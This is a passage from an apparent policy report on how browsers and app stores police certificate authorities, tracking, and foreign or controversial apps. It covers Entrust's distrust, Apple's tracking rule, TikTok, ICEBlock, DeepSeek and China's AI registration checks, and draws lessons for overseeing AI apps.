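Entrust's offence looked trivial by comparison. In March 2024 a Google engineer reported that more than 20,000 of its certificates lacked a required field. Writing for DigiCert, Nelson and Rowley (2024) put the number above 26,000 in *The Entrust distrust*. They noted that an authority must revoke such certificates within 24 hours or five days, depending on the fault. Entrust considered the omission harmless, refused to revoke the certificates and kept issuing more like them.

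Entrust agreed to revoke the certificates on 18 March, within hours of a long rebuke from Google's root programme. Censys, drawing on the public thread, found that about half of them were still valid three weeks later. Entrust explained that many of its customers replaced certificates by hand and that revocation would burden thousands of them. One participant in the debate on Mozilla's forum replied that an authority's first duty is to the web's users, not its customers, though another doubted that Entrust's shareholders would agree.

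Mozilla described the original faults as "relatively minor initially" but thought Entrust's response had made them much worse. Entrust had promised in 2020 to revoke faulty certificates on time. Mozilla asked for a full report by 7 June 2024, and a volunteer who read it found that it repeated several of the 2020 promises nearly unchanged. Google announced its decision on Entrust on 27 June, citing six years of compliance failures and broken commitments. Mozilla announced its own on 31 July in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* (Wilson, 2024).

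Public logs allowed a gentler cut-off this time. Chrome rejected Entrust certificates logged after 11 November 2024 but accepted older ones until they expired, so websites could change supplier at their next renewal. In June 2024, Censys counted 571,469 valid Entrust certificates, less than 0.1% of those Google trusted, and found that financial companies used them most.

Google said it had lost confidence in Entrust's competence, reliability and integrity. Entrust's chief executive told customers that the events had "no security implications", according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. That may have been true of the missing field, but an authority that takes weeks to revoke harmless certificates may be just as slow to revoke dangerous ones.

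Entrust kept some of the business by checking applicants for another authority, SSL.com, which issued the certificates. In January 2025 Entrust announced the sale of its public certificate business to Sectigo (Entrust, 2025), and the transfer ended that September. According to W3Techs (2026), websites leaving Entrust were going mostly to Sectigo, so Entrust's customers had substitutes.

The decision did not protect Chrome users on iPhones, where Apple's policies prevent Chrome from using its own list. It also affected software that nobody had meant to target. Ayer pointed out in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* that much other software borrows Mozilla's list. Some of it cannot apply a cut-off date and has to keep an authority or drop it entirely.

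Google has since used the same method against two smaller authorities. In May 2025 it announced that Chrome would reject certificates issued after 31 July by Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock, again because of repeated compliance failures.

### Common rules and separate decisions

The CA/Browser Forum writes requirements for certificate authorities but does not decide which authorities a browser trusts. A proposal passes only if two-thirds of the voting authorities and a majority of the voting browser makers support it. Authorities can therefore block a common rule, but they cannot stop a browser maker from adopting its own stricter rule.

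Certificate lifetimes are the clearest example. In 2019 the authorities voted down a proposal to cut the maximum from 825 days to 398. Apple then announced that its products would reject longer-lived certificates issued from September 2020, and the other large browser makers followed. In April 2025 the Forum approved a further plan from Apple with no votes against. The plan lowered the maximum to 200 days in March 2026 and sets further cuts to 100 days in 2027 and 47 days in 2029. Shorter lifetimes make it easier to expel an authority, because its old certificates expire sooner. They also push websites to automate renewal, which many of Entrust's customers had not done.

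The division between common rules and separate decisions matters under competition law. A company acting alone is mostly free to choose its suppliers, although a dominant one has less freedom. An agreement among competitors to refuse to deal with somebody is much more suspect under section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the EU treaty, and may be illegal even if there is a good safety reason for it. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a trade association tested gas burners and gave safe ones a seal of approval, and its members included utilities that refused to supply gas to burners without the seal. A manufacturer complained that the tests were not objective and that its competitors influenced them. The US Supreme Court held that this was a valid antitrust claim. American courts have since become more willing to weigh the justifications for a joint refusal.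 European Commission guidelines are also fairly favourable to common standards if anyone affected can take part in setting them, the procedure is transparent and compliance is voluntary.

The browser makers' decisions were less clearly separate in the Symantec case. In May 2017 Gerv Markham of Mozilla expected a "3-way conversation" between Symantec, Google and Mozilla about the remedy, and Mozilla later called the outcome a consensus plan. A lawyer for Symantec could have called that a joint refusal to deal. The browser makers' best defence would have been that they argued in public from published rules, and that Mozilla kept its own timetable, as its later delay showed. They again chose different dates for Entrust, with Mozilla choosing 30 November. A reader of Mozilla's forum complained that a single date would have been easier for websites.

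Separate decisions also help answer a complaint about fairness. One reader of Mozilla's DigiNotar notice objected that Mozilla had acted as "judge, jury and executioner". Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place on the list, and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. That argument would not hold if all the browser makers had agreed to act together. The argument is also weaker for Chrome than for Firefox, because few websites can do without Chrome's users. Google also had a commercial interest in removing a competitor, since it launched its own certificate authority in January 2017, the month the Symantec investigation began. The public evidence and Mozilla's separate review protect against that conflict of interest better than Google's assurances do.

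Apple and Google could likewise help write a common safety test for AI. If they agreed to exclude every developer who failed it, they would risk a claim like Radiant Burners', and excluded developers would have almost no other way onto phones.

### What an equivalent for AI would need

An AI version of this system would first need a requirement that outsiders can test. If a certificate lacks a required field, anyone with a copy can confirm it. It is seldom as easy to confirm that a model is unsafe. The model may give a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, and people can disagree about whether the answer was dangerous and whether that rate is acceptable. The facts can be unclear for certificates too, as in the dispute over whether 127 or 30,000 Symantec certificates were affected, but that dispute was about how Symantec had made its checks, not about what a correct certificate is.

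The Entrust case suggests a more modest requirement. Browser makers expelled Entrust less for its original mistake than for how it behaved afterwards, which they could judge from dates and written promises. A store could similarly check whether an AI developer reported a serious incident on time and made the repair it had promised. This would identify developers whose assurances are unreliable, though it would not establish that a model is safe.

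Auditors would need the skill to test a model, access to the version people use, and some independence from the developer who pays them. DigiNotar's record shows that passing an audit can prove little, and an AI developer can change its model soon after the audit ends. Public evidence would be harder to obtain than it is for certificates, because publishing chatbot conversations would be an intolerable invasion of privacy, while publishing a bank's certificate reveals little about anyone. Outsiders would have to rely on their own tests, users' complaints and any incidents the developer reported.

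Finally, users would need an alternative. A website can replace an Entrust certificate with one from Sectigo without its visitors noticing. People who lose a chatbot may lose their saved conversations and a tool they have built their work around, and a competing model may not do the same job. Staged distrust would not solve this, because it works for certificates only as the old ones expire, while an AI app already on a phone can keep connecting to the same model for as long as the developer runs it.

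## Apple's rule on app tracking

Apple's best-known privacy rule, App Tracking Transparency, requires apps to ask permission before they track people across other companies' apps and websites. Apple introduced it in April 2021 and can enforce only part of it automatically. If a user refuses permission, the iPhone's operating system blocks one method of tracking. For the other methods, Apple relies on a written rule, and the phone often cannot detect when a developer breaks it.

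### The identifier and the written rule

Each iPhone has an advertising identifier, a random number by which apps can recognise the device. If a weather app and a game both send this number to an advertising company, the company can tell that the same phone runs both and combine what it learns from them. Before 2021, apps could read the number unless the user had turned off access in the settings. Now an app has to show a prompt first, and Apple dictates most of its wording. If the user taps "Ask App Not to Track", the operating system gives the app a string of zeros instead of the number.

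If a user refuses tracking, the developer must also stop tracking them by other means. One of these is fingerprinting, which means recognising a phone by a combination of details such as its model, language, network carrier and software version. Apple's policy forbids developers to "derive data from a device for the purpose of uniquely identifying it" (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022, *Goodbye Tracking?*). But the operating system cannot withhold all of these details, because apps need some of them for ordinary purposes, such as displaying text in the right language.

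Apple also decides what counts as tracking. Its definition covers linking data from an app with data from other companies' apps, websites or offline sources for advertising, and sharing data with data brokers. It doesn't cover a company that follows people only through its own apps, which exempts much of what Apple does itself. Apple also makes exceptions for fraud prevention and credit scoring.

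### What changed inside the apps

Kollnig and colleagues compared two versions of 1,759 free apps from the British App Store, one from before the new rules and one updated since. They searched each app's code for tracking libraries, ready-made components from advertising and analytics companies. They also ran each app for 30 seconds without touching it and recorded what it sent over the internet. They ran the older versions on a phone with tracking allowed and the newer ones on a phone with tracking refused. Technical failures reduced the sample to 1,685 pairs.

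| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that sent the advertising identifier | 26.0% | 0% |
| Apps with at least one tracking library | 86.4% | 87.5% |
| Average number of tracking domains contacted | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Apps that sent the phone's model | 60.2% | 74.5% |
| Apps that sent the operating system version | 79.9% | 86.9% |

The technical control stopped every app from obtaining the identifier after a refusal. Almost everything else measured stayed the same or increased slightly. These increases do not prove that developers switched to fingerprinting, because an app can send the phone's model for innocent reasons, and Google's move of one service to a new address probably explains much of the rise in domains. But the companies that collected data before the rule still received enough to recognise many phones if they chose to.

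The researchers found a clear breach in nine apps. These apps contacted a server belonging to Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, which gave them a common identifier derived from details of the phone to replace the number that Apple had withheld. The researchers told Apple in November 2021. When they looked again in February 2022, some apps were still fetching the identifier. Others had moved to a new address and encrypted the exchange. The researchers could no longer read these messages, but they were about the same size as before. About ten apps tested on a newer version of the operating system did not show the behaviour. Apple may therefore have fixed the problem, but it gave the researchers no details.

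Apple has made this kind of checking difficult. It encrypts even free apps, which pushes researchers who want to examine the code into a legal grey area. The network tests required researchers to break the phone's security, and they had no public method for doing this on the newest versions of the operating system. Outsiders who suspect an app of secret tracking mostly have to trust Apple to investigate, whereas anyone can look up a faulty website certificate in a public log.

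### The labels developers write themselves

At about the same time, Apple also added a privacy label to each app's page in the store, listing the data the app collects and why. Developers fill in the label themselves, much as they do the questionnaire for age ratings.

In the sample Kollnig and colleagues collected in October 2021, 22.2% of apps were labeled as collecting no data. Of these, 80.2% contained at least one tracking library, and 68.6% contacted a known tracking company as soon as they started. Nearly all were obscure, with only three in the store's charts, so the share of downloads with a false label was probably much smaller. *Lalaine* (2022) compared the labels of 5,102 apps with their code and the data they sent, and also found false and misleading labels.

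Some developers have a reason to lie on their privacy labels. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023), which compared labels with apps' own privacy policies, cites research showing that people are less likely to download an app whose label discloses sensitive data. Other developers do not know what the libraries in their apps collect. Kollnig and colleagues suggest that Apple could catch more of these errors by automatically scanning apps for known tracking libraries. Such scans would be inexpensive and would help catch both mistakes and lies, but they would not show what happens to the data on a company's own servers.

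### Effects on advertisers and developers

Most people refused tracking when apps first asked, and most still do. PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) puts the share who agreed after the launch at 11–15%. By a different industry measure, 38% agreed in the first quarter of 2026, up from 35% a year earlier. Early estimates varied widely, so the long-term trend is uncertain.

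These refusals were expensive for businesses that depended on targeted advertising. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found Apple's rule reduced affected firms' revenue by 8 to 40%, and a 2023 study that found a 20% fall in advertising revenue. *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* (2023) estimates how much publishers in the EU lose when they cannot track a user. The average loss was 18.3% in data from a period with looser privacy rules and 23.3% in later data, when publishers could track 91% of Android users but only 17% of Apple users. These figures estimate the value of tracking, and Apple's rule is only one of the reasons publishers lost the ability to track users.

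Some expected developers to replace the lost advertising income by charging for their apps. That would have benefited Apple, which often takes a commission on payments in apps but generally gets no share of their advertising revenue. A four-year study by Reinhold Kesler, summarised by PPC Land, compared the App Store with Google Play and found that Apple's rule raised the probability of an app charging an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points.

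Apple's own advertising business was a more likely beneficiary. Kollnig and colleagues cite early press reports that Apple's share of advertising for iPhone apps had tripled. Google and Meta could also rely on data they collect directly from their own users, while small publishers had no comparable data. Kollnig and colleagues conclude that Apple "traded more privacy for more concentration of data collection" in fewer companies.

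Apple had strong private incentives to act, unlike the gatekeepers Kraakman wanted the law to compel. Privacy helped it sell phones, and the rule hampered its competitors in advertising. These motives made competition authorities suspicious of the rule's design.

### The competition cases

French advertising and media associations complained to the French competition authority in October 2020, before the rule took effect. They asked for interim measures, which are orders to prevent lasting harm while an investigation is under way. The authority refused in March 2021 but kept investigating. In March 2025 it fined Apple €150 million for its conduct from April 2021 to July 2023.

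In *Targeted advertising*, France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, accepts that Apple may protect users beyond what the law requires, but objects to how Apple did it. Agreeing to Apple's prompt does not count as valid consent under French data protection law, so publishers also had to show their own consent screen. Users therefore had to agree to tracking twice, but only had to refuse it once. Apple did not ask for consent in its own apps until the next major version of its system, and then asked only once. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, had separately fined Apple for the missing consent.

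The CNIL also gave the competition authority the most useful evidence in the case. It advised that, with a few changes, Apple's prompt could also collect the consent that French and EU law require, without weakening users' protection. This undermined Apple's best defence, that protecting privacy required inconveniencing publishers. The authority did not order particular changes. Its president said it was up to Apple to comply, according to Capital Brief's *Apple hit with 150m fine over tracking system*. Apple appealed, and *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency* lists the appeal as still undecided after a procedural ruling in April 2026.

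The Italian Competition Authority reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 and fined Apple €98.6 million. It found that Apple had imposed the terms unilaterally, that asking users for consent twice harmed developers and advertisers, and that Apple could have protected users equally well by letting developers obtain consent in a single step (Italian Competition Authority, 2025). The law firm Portolano, in *Italian competition authority fines big tech €98.6 million for exploitative abuse*, adds that Apple's stricter procedure for others helped it collect more valuable data for its own advertising. Apple said it would appeal and defended its "strong privacy protections", according to TechCentral.ie's *Italy fines Apple nearly €100m over app privacy feature* (2025).

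The German case examined the design of the prompts most closely. The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, never objected to the rule itself, and when it opened the case in June 2022, its president, Andreas Mundt, welcomed business models that use data carefully. According to PPC Land, the authority's preliminary finding was that Apple's prompt for other companies steered people towards refusing, while the prompt for Apple's own advertising steered them towards agreeing. The prompt for other companies showed a warning hand and used the word "tracking", while Apple's used the phrase "personalised advertising" and had more room to explain the benefits. The writer Nick Heer, whom Tsai (2026) quotes in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany*, points out that the button for refusing was at the top of the prompt for other apps and at the bottom of Apple's.

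Apple rejected this assessment entirely. It argues that its rule goes beyond the legal minimum to protect users, and it can point out that its own advertising does not combine data from different companies. This argument has some merit, because data that stays within one company reaches fewer strangers than data that passes through a chain of brokers. But Apple wrote the definition of tracking that makes this difference decisive, and its App Store collects identifiers that other developers may not read, including the phone's serial number. A user who objects to any profiling may not care that only one company does it. The difference also cannot justify the hand symbol or the order of the buttons, since both prompts are requests for permission to use personal data for advertising.

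In August 2026 Apple settled the German case by making binding commitments, without a fine or a finding that it had broken the law. It agreed to:

- remove the hand symbol and the word "tracking", and align the wording and button order of the two prompts more closely
- give publishers up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, instead of a sentence or two
- let publishers combine Apple's prompt with the consent request that data protection law requires

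Apple has four months to make the changes. The commitments then run for seven years, and an independent trustee will monitor them and mediate disputes with publishers. These terms are much more specific than the French fine, which left Apple to work out what a lawful prompt would look like.

The settlement satisfied neither side of the privacy debate. The complainants' press release, ZAW's *Apple must amend ATTF rules found to be in breach* (2026), calls it a major success but says the commitments fall short. It also says the authority found an infringement, although the case closed without such a finding. Reuter's commentary for the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design* (2026), argues that the authority has weakened a warning that protected people well. Mundt answers that the authority wants a free and informed choice, not a higher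 rate of consent.

Reuter has a point about the direction of the change. Apple could have ended the unequal treatment by putting the same stark warning on its own advertising, but it is making the warning for other companies milder instead. Germany's data protection authorities had viewed Apple's rule favourably, partly because many publishers do not fully comply with the law. It is too early to know whether the new prompt will lead more people to accept tracking, or whether they will understand what they are accepting.

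Apple has voluntarily extended the German design to the whole EU (Lellouche, *iPhone : Apple modifie l'App Tracking Transparency (ATT) en Europe*, 2026). It planned to introduce the new prompt with iOS 27.2 and make it mandatory in five countries (Belfiore, *En Europe, Apple sera un peu moins alarmiste sur ces apps*, 2026). In October 2026, Poland's authority made similar commitments binding, including a liaison officer for publishers' complaints (Warsaw Business Journal, *UOKiK intervenes in Apple’s App Tracking Transparency policy*, 2026). In Britain, a former antitrust official has brought a $2.7 billion class action alleging that Apple designed the feature to disadvantage developers and benefit itself (AppleInsider, *Apple sued over App Tracking Transparency in $2.7 billion class action*, 2026).

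All these authorities left the core of the rule in place, so an app still cannot read the identifier without permission. This suggests that authorities may also accept a platform's AI safety rule, provided the platform holds its own AI products to the same test and does not make compliance harder than the rule's purpose requires.

### Sharing personal data with AI services

In November 2025 Apple added AI by name to the privacy rules in its App Review Guidelines. Developers must now disclose clearly where an app will share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and get explicit permission first. Apple already required permission for sharing personal data, so the change mainly made clear that the rule covers sending a user's diary entries or photographs to an AI company.

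Under the AI rule, the operating system has no equivalent of the advertising identifier to withhold, because an app that summarises a diary has to read the diary. The developer can send the text to its own server and from there to an AI company. Someone monitoring the phone would see only a connection to the developer, as with an ordinary app. The AI rule therefore resembles the ban on fingerprinting, because Apple depends on the developer's word for what happens after the data leaves the phone.

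App reviewers can still check whether an app names the AI company and asks the user's permission, and can refuse to list an app that does neither. This should work for developers who had not thought about the matter or who care about staying in the store. It will do little about a developer who displays the right screen but ignores the user's answer, or who starts using an outside AI service through a server-side change months after approval.

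Apple does not seem to have published how many apps it has rejected or removed under the rule, and no independent study appears to have tested compliance the way Kollnig and colleagues did for tracking. Such a study would be harder because researchers would need evidence from developers' servers or from the AI companies that receive the data.

The wording could also bring back the complaint about unequal treatment. A developer who uses Apple's on-device model sends no data to an outside AI company and needs no permission under this rule, but one who uses a competitor's online model has to interrupt the user to ask for it. Apple has a sound privacy reason for that difference as long as its model keeps the data on the device. If Apple's AI features sent similar data to outside computers with a gentler prompt, or with none, competition authorities would have a case much like the one they brought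 over tracking.

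## Governments acting through app stores: TikTok, ICEBlock, DeepSeek and China

Apple wrote its own tracking rule, and regulators then objected to parts of it. Sometimes the government makes the decision and the store only carries it out. The United States has done this to TikTok by passing a statute, and to the app ICEBlock by publicly demanding its removal without a legal order. A German regulator asked Apple and Google to block the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and they refused. China requires stores to check every generative AI app before they list it.

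### TikTok: a statute with a price per user

TikTok belonged to ByteDance, a Beijing company, and many American lawmakers feared that China's government could use the app to collect data on Americans or influence what they watched. In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. The act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, forbids app stores to "distribute, maintain, or update" ByteDance's apps for people in the United States, and other companies to host them. It does not let the government enforce the ban against individual users.

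ByteDance had 270 days to sell. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but only by certifying to Congress that a sale was well advanced and that binding agreements were in place.

A store that broke the law faced a penalty of up to $5,000 for each American who accessed, maintained or updated the app as a result. TikTok had about 170 million users in the country. If 100 million of them had updated the app through Apple's store after the deadline, Apple could have owed up to $500 billion, more than its revenue of $391 billion in its 2024 financial year. Its profit that year, about $94 billion, would have covered the maximum penalty for fewer than 19 million users. With automatic updates, a store could have updated the app for that many users within days.

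The stores had little to gain by taking the risk. At a 30% commission, a user would have had to spend nearly $17,000 in TikTok for the store to earn back one maximum penalty. A court might have set a much lower penalty, but lawyers would have advised against relying on that.

TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users challenged the law as a violation of free speech. On 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court upheld it without dissent in *TikTok v. Garland*. The court assumed that the law restricted speech and asked whether it served an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. It held that keeping the data of 170 million Americans from a foreign adversary was such an interest, and that TikTok could continue under a new owner. The court based its judgment on data collection, not on the fear that China would manipulate the videos people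 saw. The same reasoning could support a law against a foreign chatbot, since people tell chatbots a lot about themselves.

Late on 18 January, Apple and Google removed TikTok and ByteDance's other apps, including the video editor CapCut. They also removed *Marvel Snap*, a card game made by a studio in California, because a ByteDance subsidiary published it. People who already had the apps could not update them or reinstall them once deleted. TikTok also shut down its own service in the United States, then restored it the next day when Donald Trump, the president-elect, promised not to enforce the law.

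The stores were more cautious than TikTok. Trump ordered the Department of Justice on 20 January not to enforce the law for 75 days, but Apple and Google kept TikTok out until 13 February. A presidential order does not repeal a statute, and a later administration would normally have five years to sue for penalties. The stores restored the app only after Attorney General Pam Bondi sent them written assurances. Letters published that July show that the department told the companies it was permanently giving up its claims against them. It is doubtful that an attorney general can do this, because under the statute she "shall" investigate possible violations and pursue those she finds.

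Trump then postponed enforcement several more times, although the statute allowed only one extension and he had not made the required certification. In January 2026 ByteDance transferred TikTok's American business to a joint venture led by Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati investment company MGX. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% stake that can count as foreign control under the statute. The Department of Justice's *Foreign Adversary Apps* explains that a sale must also rule out continuing operational ties. Critics doubt that this sale does, because the venture licenses ByteDance's recommendation algorithm.

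The law forced a change of ownership a year late, in large part because it threatened the app stores. It also left the stores dependent on the president's goodwill for that year, since they were openly doing what the law prohibited.

The president can use the same law against other apps after a public notice and a report to Congress. Apart from ByteDance's own apps, though, the law covers only services that have more than a million monthly users and let people see content made by other users. A chatbot that keeps every conversation private may therefore fall outside it, even if it sends a lot of data abroad.

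### ICEBlock: a demand without an order

ICEBlock let iPhone users report where they had seen officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. It had more than a million users, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represents its developer, Joshua Aaron. In July 2025, US Attorney General Pam Bondi suggested on Fox News that Aaron was under investigation and said "he better watch out" (Michigan Public, 2025). Pressure on such apps grew after a deadly shooting at an ICE office in Dallas that September.

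Apple removed ICEBlock on 2 October. Bondi announced the same day that her department had contacted Apple "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app" (quoted in EFF's *Amended Complaint*, 2026). Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about "safety risks". The guideline it cited to developers prohibits defamatory, discriminatory or mean-spirited content, according to AppleInsider's *ICE monitoring app takedowns violated the First Amendment*. That guideline does not clearly apply to a map of police sightings.

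Google had never carried ICEBlock, but it removed a similar app, Red Dot, the next day. It reportedly described ICE agents as a "vulnerable group" (Sethi, 2025, *No Kings, No Monopolies*). It also said that apps with user content must moderate it. Apple went further and removed Eyes Up, an app for sharing videos of ICE operations. The safety argument is weaker for Eyes Up, because a recording of a past arrest does not show an attacker where officers are now.

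Removal hurt ICEBlock more than it would hurt most AI products. Tsai (2025), in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*, notes that the service had no website or Android version, so it would eventually lose its users as they changed phones. Red Dot's users could at least sideload it. The ACLU of Maine warns that sideloading may become harder, because Google plans to block apps from unverified developers on nearly all Android phones. A government could then ask Google to withdraw a developer's verification, and users would have no easy way to install the app.

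If Bondi had ordered the removal, Aaron could have challenged the order under the First Amendment, which protects speech from the government. The amendment does not stop a private company from removing an app, so to win, a developer has to show that officials coerced the company.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, accused Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, of pressing insurers to drop it. It said she had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer stopped working with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may criticise speech and try to persuade others not to support it, but may not threaten to use government power to suppress it. Courts must ask whether someone could reasonably take an official's conduct, in context, as a threat of punishment. Relevant evidence includes the official's words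 and tone, the official's power over the recipient, how the recipient understood the conduct, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

By that test, the word "demanding" strengthens Aaron's case, as does Bondi's position as head of the department that was suing Apple for monopolising the smartphone market. But her public statement mentioned no penalty if Apple refused, and a court may want evidence of what officials said in private. US senators' later request that the stores remove Grok, xAI's chatbot, is easier to defend, because a few senators cannot prosecute a company.

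*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided the same year, is another obstacle for Aaron. The Supreme Court rejected that case, which concerned officials' pressure on social media companies, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused the removals they complained about. Calvert (2026), in *Free Speech, Jawboning, and Aaron v. Bondi*, considered it inevitable that the two rulings would be followed by another lawsuit over jawboning, the American term for informal government pressure on private companies to suppress speech.

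Aaron sued Bondi and other officials on 8 December 2025. He did not sue Apple, as Bloomberg Government's *Bondi, Noem Sued for Pushing Apple to Block Anti-ICE App* (2025) notes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi* sets out the arguments:

- The government says that Apple had its own reasons to moderate content, that nobody threatened it, and that Aaron's fear of prosecution is speculative.
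- Aaron answers that Bondi publicly took credit for the removal. He says that warnings from four officials made him abandon an Android version, change his travel plans and switch to encrypted communications.

The docket showed no ruling on the government's request to dismiss the case by mid-November 2026, more than a year after the removal.

The government can cite Apple's history to argue that the company has long objected to apps that locate police, while Aaron can cite it to argue that Apple tends to object after an official complains. In 2011 senators asked Apple to remove apps that warned drivers of drunk-driving checkpoints. According to Tsai, Apple at first defended the apps as good for public safety, then banned them after senators questioned one of its executives at a hearing. In 2019 it removed HKmap Live, which protesters in Hong Kong used to follow police movements.

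A second lawsuit has gone better for developers. Mark Hodges, the creator of Eyes Up, sued in February 2026 with Kae Rosado, who ran a Facebook group about ICE sightings in Chicago. Facebook had disabled the group. In April a federal judge temporarily barred officials from pressing the platforms to suppress the app and the group. He called posts by Bondi and the former homeland security secretary "thinly veiled threats", as Engadget's *Judge sides with creators of banned ICE trackers* reports. FIRE, the free speech group that represented the plaintiffs, announced in *VICTORY* that the government had agreed on 12 November to a permanent order.

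The order restrains officials but leaves Apple free to apply its guidelines as it likes. It also came thirteen months after the removals. An app that people need during a particular wave of arrests may be of little use by then, even if its developer wins.

### DeepSeek: requests from regulators

DeepSeek's chatbot became one of the world's most downloaded apps in January 2025. The company stores users' conversations on servers in China, and several data protection authorities quickly asked what it did with those conversations. In Italy, the app disappeared from both stores within about a day of the authority's first questions, before the authority issued a formal order. DeepSeek told the Italian authority that European law did not apply to it.

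South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission had more success by persuading the developer. It sent DeepSeek questions on 31 January, then recommended that the company suspend the app while it fixed the problems. DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and new downloads stopped on 15 February. Existing users could still use the app, and anyone could use the website, so the commission advised people not to enter personal information.

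In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The data included what users typed into the chatbot, which went to a company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped that transfer, published a privacy policy in Korean and let users keep their messages out of training. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

The suspension lasted ten weeks and led to specific fixes. The stores played a minor part because DeepSeek cooperated so that it could return to the Korean market.

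In Germany, DeepSeek did not cooperate. On 6 May 2025, Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, asked it to meet the legal conditions for sending data to China or withdraw its app from German stores. EU law allows such transfers if the European Commission has found that the other country protects data adequately, which it has not found for China, or if the company provides equivalent safeguards. DeepSeek did not convince Kamp that it provided them. Chinese authorities have wide access to companies' data, and users have no enforceable rights against those authorities.

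European authorities usually impose fines for such violations, and blocking an app over them would have been new, according to heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores*. But DeepSeek had no office in the EU, and Kamp decided against a fine because she could not have enforced it in China, according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore. Kraakman recommended gatekeepers for this kind of case.

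On 27 June the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) therefore reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act. That article lets anyone notify a platform of illegal content and requires the platform to review the notice promptly and decide what to do. The Star's *Berlin data protection authority joins moves against DeepSeek* (2025) noted that authorities in South Korea, Italy, Taiwan and Australia were already acting on DeepSeek.

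Pulse-Z's *Deutsche Datenschutzbehörde vs. chinesische KI* (2025) reported in September that Google had said it did not intend to remove the app. By the end of the year Apple had refused too. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, does not give their reasons. It says the office will use the stores' complaint procedure and may then go to an out-of-court dispute body.

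The stores could refuse because a notice under Article 16 is not an order, even when a regulator sends it. A platform that knows about illegal content and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability. But under the act, a notice establishes that knowledge only if a careful company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A photograph of child abuse plainly meets that standard, but lawyers could argue for years about whether China's surveillance laws make a chatbot's data transfers unlawful.

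There is a good case for the stores' refusal, because if Apple and Google had to accept every regulator's legal opinion, a single official could remove an app from a country without a judge or even a formal decision. But Kamp's office had examined the transfers, asked the developer for evidence and consulted colleagues in three other German states. Apple did more for Bondi, who published no legal finding, than for Kamp, who had put hers in writing. The obvious difference is that Bondi's department had far more power to hurt Apple, although Apple may also have thought the risk to officers more urgent than the risk to data.

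Blocking the app would have addressed Kamp's concern better than it would address many AI risks, because the harm Kamp described comes from DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek also publishes open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, so a German company could offer one from servers in Germany without sending conversations to China. However, people could still reach DeepSeek's service through its website if the stores removed the app.

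### China: a duty to check before listing

China's rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated or altered media, have required app stores since January 2023 to check whether an app's developer has completed the mandatory security assessment and registration. Stores must check even if no one has complained about the app, and they must refuse, suspend or remove it if the developer has not completed these steps.

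China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require companies to register a service offered to the Chinese public with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. About two weeks before the rules took effect, Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store, according to press counts. Many were small apps that passed questions to OpenAI's models. Apple told developers that their apps contained content illegal in China and that the technology needed a licence there.

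These small developers had no realistic way to comply, because OpenAI does not offer its service in China and had not registered its models. Chinese companies did register their models, and by the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services, 238 of them that year. Local offices had separately recorded 105 apps that used a registered model.

Checking a registration is much easier for a store than examining a model. Under technical guidance published in 2024, developers should maintain at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The developer and the regulator handle these tests, so the store only has to confirm that the registration exists, which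 takes a reviewer a few minutes.

This division of labour means that app stores do not have to test AI models themselves, which Apple could not do in a 13-minute app review. A public body with technical staff sets the test, and the store refuses any app that has not passed. The arrangement does not catch changes made to a model on the server after registration.

The list of risks in the tests begins with violations of "core socialist values", a category that covers criticism of the political system. It also includes discrimination and violations of privacy. A chatbot that explains the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square would fail for the same formal reason as one that explains how to make a bomb. A store cannot enforce the useful part of the standard without the political part, because a single registration number covers both.

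Since 1 September 2025, stores have had a further duty under China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*. The measures require two kinds of label on AI-generated material. One is visible or audible to people, such as a caption on a video, and the other is hidden in the file's data. Article 7 deals with app stores and has two parts:

1. When a store reviews an app for listing, it must require the developer to state whether the app offers AI generation.
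2. If it does, the store must check the developer's materials about how the app labels what it generates.

The rule requires stores to check "materials", so a store can comply by reading documents without generating an image. This takes little effort and will catch developers who have never heard of the rule. But a dishonest developer can describe labels that the app does not apply, much as many developers misdescribed their apps in Apple's privacy labels. Testing would take little more effort, because a reviewer could generate one image and look for the caption, and a program could read the hidden label.

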